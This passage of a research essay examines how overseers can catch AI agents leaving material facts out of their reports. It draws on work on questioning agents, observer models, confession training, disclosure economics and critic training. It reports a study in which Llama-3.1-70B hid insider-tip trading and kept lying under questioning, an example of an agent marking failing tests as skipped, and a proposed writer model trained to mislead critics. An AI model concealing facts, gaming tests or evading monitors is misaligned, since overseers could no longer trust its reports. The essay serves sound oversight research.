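A model's answers can also influence what the judge asks next, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. An agent that answers a question about testing with an interesting detail about rounding may draw the next question towards rounding. The paper's remedy is to accept an answer only if it passes a set of checks. Each check must have a known limit on how often it accepts a false claim, and that limit must hold whatever was said earlier in the conversation. This protects an overseer against false answers, but the overseer still has to choose checks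 that cover the missing fact.

### Asking the agent what it did

An overseer can ask exactly the right direct question and still not learn what an agent withheld. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that managed a simulated investment portfolio. The agent received public advice to hold a company's shares and a private tip that the company was about to merge. The prompts did not instruct it to trade on the tip or to hide anything. If it bought the shares and concealed the reason in its report, its manager asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

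In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to answer without revealing the tip. It then told the manager that the purchase was "certainly well-timed" and that its algorithms had identified the company's potential. It did not say whether it had known about the merger, and it gave a false reason for buying the shares.

The manager's follow-up question rarely ended the deception. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and 90.8% of those runs produced a deceptive report. When the manager then asked a follow-up question, the agents kept up the deception in 96.5% of cases. Teams of three agents traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs, and those that gave a deceptive report kept up the deception in 99.8% of cases.

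These rates are unlikely to apply to most agents in use today. All seven were older open-weight models, and some prompts told them to pursue profit ruthlessly or put them under threat. The manager also questioned only agents that had already been deceptive. An agent that had forgotten something would have no reason to hide it, so questions should work much better on careless agents than on strategic ones. The study shows that an overseer can't treat a reassuring answer as strong evidence when the agent has something to hide.

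Training for honesty prevented many deceptive reports but rarely made a deceptive agent confess when questioned. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of honest behaviour, including admissions of earlier dishonesty. The share of all single-agent runs with a deceptive report fell from 32% to 19%, and the share in which the deception survived questioning fell from 31% to 16%. These figures imply that about 84% of the remaining deceptive reports still survived questioning.

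Further training, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's own responses, reduced the share of runs with lasting deception to 6%. It also made the agents less likely to trade on the tip.

### Training a separate observer

Researchers can train another channel to report on an agent instead of trying to make the agent more forthcoming. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer" that shares the assistant's weights but has a separate role in the conversation. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers. The observer has access to the same internal computation that produced the assistant's response, and the researchers train it only to be accurate.

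The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B, using questions whose answers they could check. For some questions, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and they compared its prediction with several real responses. For others, they instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the behaviour without seeing the instruction.

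The table shows how well different methods detected misbehaviour in five new tests, measured by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant | 0.776 |
| Decode the assistant's internal activity with a separately trained model | 0.796 |
| Have an outside model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Ask the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Give the assistant the observer's training and ask it | 0.877 |
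| Ask the observer | 0.907 |

Asking the assistant directly was the worst of these methods, but still far better than guessing. It improved to 0.892 after the researchers trained the observer, even though they had not trained the assistant to answer such questions. They don't know why, but the ability to report accurately may have spread from the observer to the assistant, since both use the same weights, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise.

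The evidence that shared weights help is mixed. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without access to the assistant's internal computation, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the training may have made the other two worse at the task. The observer's lead also disappeared when the methods reasoned before stating a probability, with the observer scoring 0.823 and an outside model 0.822.

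The main limitation for an overseer worried about omissions is that none of the tests checked whether a report had left out a material fact. They covered changing a moral judgement to please the user, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, falsely claiming to be human or to have run code, and letting values influence numerical estimates. The researchers also scored only yes-or-no answers about a behaviour they had already named. An overseer can use such a detector to ask whether the agent skipped any tests, but not yet to find out what else is missing, because nobody has measured how accurate the observer's longer answers are.

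The researchers warn against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. Developers would therefore have to use the observer only to detect problems and rely on other signals to train agents to disclose them.

### Training a model to confess

An overseer can make an open request for a confession without suspecting anything in particular. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate confession after its answer, stating how well it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating on a task without losing any reward for the task.

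The model often confessed to faults that it had lied about or left out of its main answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. This result is more directly relevant to omissions than the observer tests are. In the refund example, the agent could leave its original report unchanged but disclose in its confession that it had skipped three failing tests.

A confession can still be incomplete, because the model can only confess to what it recognises as a fault. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives this as a limit on all honest self-reports. The training also needs a grader to decide whether each confession is honest, and a grader that doesn't notice an omission will reward the incomplete confession. Training on tasks with planted temptations would make grading easier, because the researchers would know what the model ought to admit.

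Separating the rewards also becomes harder once people use the model. Overseers may reject work because of what a confession contains. If developers later train the model on which work overseers accepted, the model could learn to confess less.

*No One Monitor Fits All* found that the best strategy depended on both the monitoring model and the type of task, so neither questioning, debate nor simply reading the transcript is likely to work best everywhere.

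### What an overseer can infer from silence

If an agent could easily have proved that every test passed but chose not to, an overseer has some reason to suspect that a test failed. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed this idea into an economic theory of disclosure. They showed that, under certain conditions, a buyer's scepticism is enough to make a seller reveal everything.

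Suppose an agent's work is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the overseer, and each value is equally likely. The agent knows the value. It can prove the value at no loss to itself by attaching a log it can't alter, or it can stay silent. The overseer gives the work a score equal to its expected value, and the agent wants the highest possible score.

If every agent stayed silent, the overseer would score silence at 2.5, the average of the four possible values (1, 2, 3 and 4). An agent whose work is worth 3 or 4 would then do better by proving it. The overseer can work this out, so it infers that a silent agent's work is likely worth 1 or 2, and it lowers the score for silence to 1.5. That gives an agent with work worth 2 a reason to disclose as well.

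| Agents that stay silent | Score for silence | Agents that would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

The argument works for any number of levels. The overseer scores silence at the average value of the silent agents' work. Unless all that work has the same value, the best of it is worth more than the average, so the agent who did it would gain by disclosing. That disclosure lowers the average for the agents who are still silent, and the process repeats until silence means the worst possible value. The overseer can then identify even the worst agent's work from its silence.

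This result depends on the overseer being sceptical. If the overseer keeps scoring silence at 2.5, agents with work worth 1 or 2 will stay silent and score, on average, one point more than their work deserves.

### When the agent may not know

Silence is also less revealing when the agent might have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines the case where investors don't know whether a manager has information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

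In the example above, let p be the probability that the agent has the log, and let W be the set of values that an agent with the log would hide. The score for silence is then

$$v = \frac{2.5(1-p) + \frac{p}{4}\sum_{i \in W} i}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{4}|W|}$$

The numerator adds up the value of all the work behind silent reports, and the denominator is the probability of silence. An informed agent hides any value below v.

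If p is 0.5, agents with work worth 1 or 2 stay silent and receive a score of about 2.17. If p is 0.9, only agents with work worth 1 stay silent, and their score is about 1.46. The agent with work worth 2 discloses once p exceeds two thirds. The agent with work worth 1 never has to disclose, as long as there is some chance that it didn't know.

A long task makes this excuse more plausible. If the refund agent's notes no longer mentioned the skipped tests by step 300, the agent may really not have known about them when it wrote the report. The overseer can check the log for what entered the agent's context to reduce the uncertainty, as Smyth and colleagues did in their study of overclaiming. The overseer can also require the agent to save every test result to a file and read that file before reporting. Neither step guarantees that the agent understood what it saw.

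### People are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed it. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one.

According to the theory, players should reveal almost every number, and guessers should treat silence as a 1. In practice, players revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. The players predicted this fairly accurately, so withholding low numbers made sense. The guessers' mistakes were associated with a lack of repeated feedback. Overseers often lack such feedback too, since someone who approves a report with a hidden gap may not find out for months,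 if at all.

The guessers at least knew that the other player had withheld a number. But the original refund report presents 48 passes and no failures as if that were the whole result, so a trusting overseer could accept it without realising that anything was missing. An overseer that treated every unmentioned event as bad news would reject every report, because reports, for good reasons, leave out most of what happens in a log.

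The overseer can make omissions visible by having every agent fill in a checklist for the task's domain. For a coding task, the checklist could include the usual questions about test results, along with whether the agent changed any tests and which files it did not open. The agent must be able to answer with little effort, and the overseer must be able to check the answers against a log that the agent can't alter. If an answer is missing or vague, the overseer should assume the worst plausible answer until the agent gives a better one.

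Even with these rules, an agent will disclose more only if it has learned that withholding information won't benefit it. The theory assumes that the sender anticipates how the receiver will respond, but a language model may not. Developers could teach it not to expect a benefit by consistently giving low rewards to blank answers during training. The refund agent would then have to report the three skipped tests or give a false number, which anyone could disprove by counting the tests in the log.

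## Can a critic be trained to look for gaps?

An automated search for better prompts did not fix Fox and colleagues' judges, but developers can also train the critic itself, adjusting its weights so that it produces more of whatever was rewarded. A critic rewarded for naming missing facts might become good at finding them, though the best-known critics have mostly been rewarded for other things.

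### Critiques that people wrote

Early critic training included critiques of missing information. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to imitate more than 15,000 human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

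The researchers then asked people to write as many critiques of a summary as they could, alone or after seeing eight critiques from the model. People with the model's help found about 50% more flaws in total. The biggest increase was in critiques about coverage, meaning relevant information that the summary lacked. Many of the extra critiques were minor, so part of the increase may be nitpicking.

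A second result is harder to explain that way. Writers made some summaries deliberately misleading and recorded the flaw they intended. People found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers had instructions to vary the flaws, which included false statements as well as missing important details, so these figures don't measure omissions alone either.

People highlighted the summary when they wrote an accuracy critique, but for a coverage critique they had to highlight the part of the source that the summary had missed. The coverage requirement would suit a critic of agents' reports, because a critic that has to point to a line in the agent's log can't just complain that the report seems incomplete.

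Saunders and colleagues also trained critics on a toy task in which a model put a list of words in alphabetical order. The critic had to name a missing word, an extra one, or two in the wrong order. A program could easily generate thousands of correct critiques by comparing the lists, but no program can do the same for an agent's report.

Their models also seemed to detect some flaws that they couldn't describe. When the researchers used a model to choose the better of two summaries, its numerical quality score worked better than its written critiques, even with larger models. The score may have reflected clues unrelated to any flaw, such as a particular writer's style. But if models do detect that a report is incomplete without being able to name the missing fact, training should reward them for naming it.

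### Bugs that people planted

The closest precedent for planting omissions comes from computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and an answer and comments on faults in the code. Most of the training data came from a process they call tampering:

1. A contractor edits a working answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
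2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code, knowing exactly what is wrong with it.
4. A separate model learns to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT trains to write critiques that this model rates highly.

The check in the second step was lenient. A critic that catches a bug 80% of the time has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing it at least once in three attempts, and the researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule. The check still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

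CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters need a known bug to agree on which critique is better. That need should be even greater for omissions, since a rater who hasn't noticed that a fact is missing can't reward a critic for finding it.

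CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quotation from the answer, but a fact missing from a report leaves nothing to quote. The version trained only on planted bugs also learned to skip many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. A critic trained mainly on deleted test failures could likewise learn to overlook files the agent didn't read.

Critics that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to invent one or complain about trifles. The researchers managed this trade-off with a search that generates 28 possible critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

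$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

Raising λ favours thorough critiques over cautious ones. Developers can change λ without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and invented fewer.

Training didn't enable critics to find every bug. In a separate experiment, an early critic did not significantly help contractors choose between right and wrong solutions to hard competition problems.

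### Rewarding the corrected answer

Paying people to plant bugs and rate critiques is expensive. A cheaper method is to let a model revise its answer after reading a critique and reward the critic if the revision is right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this method alone trains critics poorly.

In their setup, an actor model answers a maths question, a critic model comments, and the actor tries again. Only the critic changes during training. Let r(y) be 1 if the actor's first answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define r(y′) the same way for the revised answer y′. The researchers tried three rewards.

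| Reward for the critic | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|
| r(y′) | Too conservative: it left many wrong answers alone |
| r(y′) − r(y) | Too conservative |
| 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right one stays right, otherwise 0 | Too aggressive: it also talked the actor out of right answers |

It makes sense that r(y′) and r(y′) − r(y) had similar effects. The actor gives its first answer before the critic writes anything, so subtracting r(y) doesn't change which critique gets the highest reward.

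The third reward encourages a critic to object even when it thinks the answer is probably right. Suppose an objection is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If q is the critic's confidence that the answer is right, objecting raises its expected reward when 1 − q > 0.2q, or when q is below 83%.

Xi and colleagues traced the problem to the critic's verdicts. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other. They therefore split the training into two stages. In stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the actor's revision doesn't count. In stage II, the critic earns

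$$r(y') + \beta \cdot v$$

where v is 1 for a correct verdict and β sets how much the verdict matters. Both stages also penalise the critic for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The table shows results on a set of competition maths problems, with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as actor and critic.

| Critic | Actor's final answers right | Critic's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
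| Imitates example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL, rewarded for the revised answer | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The verdict reward seems to matter more than having two stages. With a smaller model, skipping stage I lowered the share of correct verdicts from 82.8% to 79.7%. The drop was small because stage II also rewards verdicts. Removing the verdict reward and its drift penalty from stage II lowered the share to 77.7%.

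The critics did not transfer well to harder questions. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level science and finance as well as maths, one actor got only 21.6% of its answers right, so a critic that rejected every answer would have given the correct verdict 78.4% of the time. Critique-RL's critic gave the correct verdict 51.1% of the time. That was about twice as often as the other trained critics, but it must still have accepted many wrong answers.

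### What these rewards teach about omissions

A critic rewarded based on the final answer has no reason to mention a gap that leaves the answer unchanged. In the refund example, suppose a program grades the agent's work by running the tests and counting failures. The agent marked the three failing tests as skipped, so the program finds no failures and grades the work as correct.

Under the stage II reward, a critic that approves this work earns 1 + β. A critic that rejects it because of the skipped tests loses β for a "wrong" verdict. If the agent then switches the tests back on, they fail, the revised work counts as wrong, and the critic earns nothing. Training would therefore teach the critic not to mention the skipped tests, even though that is what the overseer most needs to know.

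A better grader would solve this case by treating skipped tests as failures, but somebody would have to anticipate the trick. The problem also arises outside tests. An agent may recommend the right supplier but leave out that it checked only two of the ten candidates. Because the recommendation is right, the critic earns no reward for pointing out the omission.

Xi and colleagues also tried their method on news summaries, which have no single right answer. A separate reward model scored each summary before and after revision. Training cut the critic's average error in predicting these scores from 2.77 points out of 10 to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored slightly higher. But the critic was learning to match the reward model, so if that model overlooks missing facts, as Fox and colleagues' judges did, the critic will learn to overlook them too.

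*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds a second test. In its method, which Jin, Li and colleagues call critique distillation, a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers and the stronger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The original answer doesn't have to be wrong, so a critique about an omission that leaves the answer unchanged could be kept.

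However, this method trains the stronger model, which writes the answer, rather than the critic. While seeing the critique, the stronger model assigns a probability to each possible next word at every point in its original answer. It then learns to give similar probabilities without seeing the critique. Applied to agents, this might teach them to disclose a gap before anyone asks, but it wouldn't make the critic better at finding one.

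The results on reasoning are also weak. Average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there.

Jin and colleagues count a general hint, such as "a condition is missing", as useful because the stronger model can work out the details. The refund agent could also work out the details if told that its test results look incomplete, since it has the log. An overseer can't do much with such a hint, and a critic could attach the same hint to every report.

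### Incomplete answer keys as rewards

Training also suffers when the list that defines a good answer has gaps. Chen and colleagues had models write answer keys, then rewarded models in training for answers that matched the keys. A model trained this way learns to avoid right answers that are missing from the key and to give wrong answers that are in it.

When a mechanical rule decided which words belonged, training on a model-written answer key lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with training on a complete key. The loss was small because the model-written key contained about 93% of the right answers. On the WordNet task, the loss was 18.5 points, and across five different models it ranged from 18.5 to 32.0. Both the 1.9-point and the 18.5-point losses appeared in all six pairs of training runs. If the choice of key made no difference, all six pairs would favor the same key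 only once in 32 times.

The larger figure is harder to interpret because a model could lose points for learning a real synonym that WordNet lacks. Keys can also contain wrong words, so neither figure measures the effect of omissions alone.

An agent trained to satisfy a critic can leave any gap the critic misses without losing reward. Training the critic also requires a list of what each report lacks. If that list is incomplete, the critic will lose reward when it correctly identifies an unlisted omission.

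Models can't easily fill the gaps in such a list. Chen and colleagues had a model write ten versions of a key, pooled the words, and asked the same model to judge each one. The pool contained at most 55% of the right words, and the final keys were no better overall than a single attempt. Deleting a known fact from a complete report avoids this problem.

### Training on planted deletions

None of these studies trained a critic on complete reports with one fact deleted, or tested whether a critic could find kinds of omission it had not met in training. Their methods can be combined with Fox and colleagues' paired notes into a design that would do both:

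1. **Collect real runs.** Save the full logs and final reports of agents doing several kinds of work, such as fixing software, analysing data and reviewing documents.
2. **Complete each report.** Models list the facts in the log, and people decide which ones would change an overseer's decision. Any that the report lacks go in. This version is the clean twin.
3. **Delete one fact.** Remove it everywhere it appears, then check that a reader can't recover it and that the report still reads naturally.
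4. **Show the critic the log and one version.** The critic sees the other version only in a separate session. It either names one missing fact and cites the log, or passes the report.
5. **Reward only the right fact.** The critic earns 1 for naming the deleted fact, loses c for naming anything else, and gets 0 for passing the report.
6. **Hold back whole categories.** Test the critic on a domain and a kind of omission that it never saw in training.

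For the refund report, the critic would earn credit for writing that the agent had skipped three foreign-currency tests at step 40, but not for writing that the testing section could be more thorough.

Requiring the critic to name the gap matters because a critic can reject a faulty report for the wrong reason. Writing about oversight in general, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies check whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether it identified the actual flaw. A judge that relies on a misleading clue may do well until the clue stops predicting the right verdict. Their collection of flawed solutions, in subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban, records the specific error in each one so that researchers can check whether a judge found it.

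Step 2 would probably take the most work, because agents' logs can be far longer than Fox and colleagues' transcripts. The test in step 6 could also use omissions that nobody planted. For example, Smyth and colleagues recorded which files each agent opened, so a tester can tell exactly what an agent should have disclosed when it claimed a full review.

### When a flag is worth raising

The penalty c determines how sure the critic has to be. If the critic believes with probability p that it has found the missing fact, flagging the report earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and passing it earns 0. Flagging therefore pays only when

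$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty c | Confidence needed to flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The critic's confidence that the fact it names is the missing one is p. If a critic is 90% sure that something is missing but only 40% sure what it is, p is 0.36. Flagging then raises its expected reward only if c, the penalty for a wrong flag relative to the reward for a correct one, is below about 0.56. Rewarding the critic for naming the missing fact is stricter than rewarding a yes-or-no verdict, and it encourages the critic to go back to the log.

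The penalty also has to allow for how common omissions are. Half of the training reports have a gap, because every faulty report is paired with a clean twin. With c at 3, the critic learns to flag a report when the odds of being right are at least 3 to 1. If only one report in ten has a gap in actual use, the odds before reading are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so evidence that gave odds of 3 to 1 in training gives odds of only 3 to 9. The critic's least certain flags would then be right 25% of the time instead of 75%.

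Developers could correct for this by multiplying the training penalty by 9, to 27, so that the critic flags only when it is 96% sure. But a critic that is usually wrong at first might then learn never to flag anything. Starting with a low penalty and raising it as the critic improves would probably work better. Developers could also leave the penalty alone and adjust the threshold after training, using real reports, if the critic gives a confidence with each flag.

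### Having a model write the hard cases

Training examples made by deleting a sentence from a complete report are often easy for a critic. The complete refund report, for example, might include both "48 of 51 tests pass" and a sentence about the skipped tests. If only that sentence is deleted, the critic can subtract 48 from 51 and see that three tests are unaccounted for. An agent trying to hide those three tests would also leave out the 51.

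Red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could supply harder cases. One model, the writer, gets a log and a material fact to conceal. It writes a report and earns a reward if the critic fails to name the fact. The critic then trains on the reports where it missed the fact, and the two models repeat the process.

The rules have to stop the writer from winning in easier ways than leaving out an important fact. They must require every statement in its report to be true, because otherwise the writer will lie. The researchers have to choose the fact to leave out beforehand, or the writer will hide something trivial. The writer should also produce complete reports in the same style, or the critic may learn that polished reports are the dishonest ones. Some reports of each kind should stress an unrelated success, which would train the critic not to be distracted by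 emphasis.

Some evidence suggests that this approach produces harder cases. When contractors in the CriticGPT study had to fool a critic, the bugs they planted became harder for both researchers and critics to find. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant such bugs as a next step. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions to school maths problems while training another model to catch them. Both experiments used errors, so it is still unclear whether the method works for omissions.

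A writer might also find one trick that works and use it constantly. Because CriticGPT overlooked kinds of error that were rare in its training, the critic's training should still include ordinary deletions and real omissions. Developers would have to avoid using the writer for real work, since they would have trained it to mislead overseers.

### Critics that spot the editing

A critic might learn to recognise deletions by the traces they leave, such as a paragraph that ends abruptly or a pronoun that refers to nothing. It would then do well in training but fail on real reports, which lack these traces because the missing sentence was never written.

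Having the same model rewrite both versions from scratch would remove many of these traces. Researchers could also delete an unimportant fact from the clean version, so that both versions are missing something but only one is missing a material fact. The requirement to name the missing fact also helps, because a rough join in the text shows that something is gone but not what it was.

Researchers could check for remaining traces by training a classifier to tell the two versions apart without seeing the log. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check on their planted bugs. Small models struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code, so the bugs had no obvious giveaway. Larger models did better, but this is hard to interpret because they may have found the bugs themselves. Hiding the log makes the test cleaner for omissions, but a classifier could still use legitimate clues, such as the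 lack of test results in a report on software.

### Critics that ask for everything

A critic can easily catch omissions by asking for more, as the largest Qwen model did with the answer keys. Including matching examples with nothing left out, and penalizing each false flag, removes the incentive to do this. Letting the critic name only one missing fact stops it from listing many in the hope that one is right.

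The evidence that training can reduce false complaints is encouraging but incomplete. CriticGPT produced substantially fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate of both as quite high.

A critic can also lose c for a correct flag if a supposedly complete report lacks a second important fact and the critic names it. With enough such cases, the critic will learn not to flag real omissions. People should therefore check a sample of the flags on clean twins against the logs, correct the reports that turn out to be incomplete, and rescore the critic.

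### Agents that pad their reports

If an agent trains against a critic that penalizes omissions, the safest response may be to report everything. The three skipped tests would then be in the report, but the overseer might never reach them.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point when the critic catches a material omission and k points for each fact it includes in the report. If the critic catches a fraction d of material omissions, the agent should include a fact with probability q of being material when qd > k. With d at 0.4 and no penalty for length, it should include any fact that has a chance of being material. If k is 0.04, it should include only facts with more than a 10% chance. A strict limit on length would have a similar effect, and routine details could go in an attached checklist.

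Neither the CriticGPT study nor the Critique-RL study could have shown whether an agent trained against a critic pads its reports. McAleese and colleagues did not use their critic to train another model, and Xi and colleagues kept the actor fixed while the critic learned. A direct test would train an agent against the critic, then give people the same few minutes to read its reports from before and after training. If people made better decisions with the later reports, the agent would have learned to disclose what matters.
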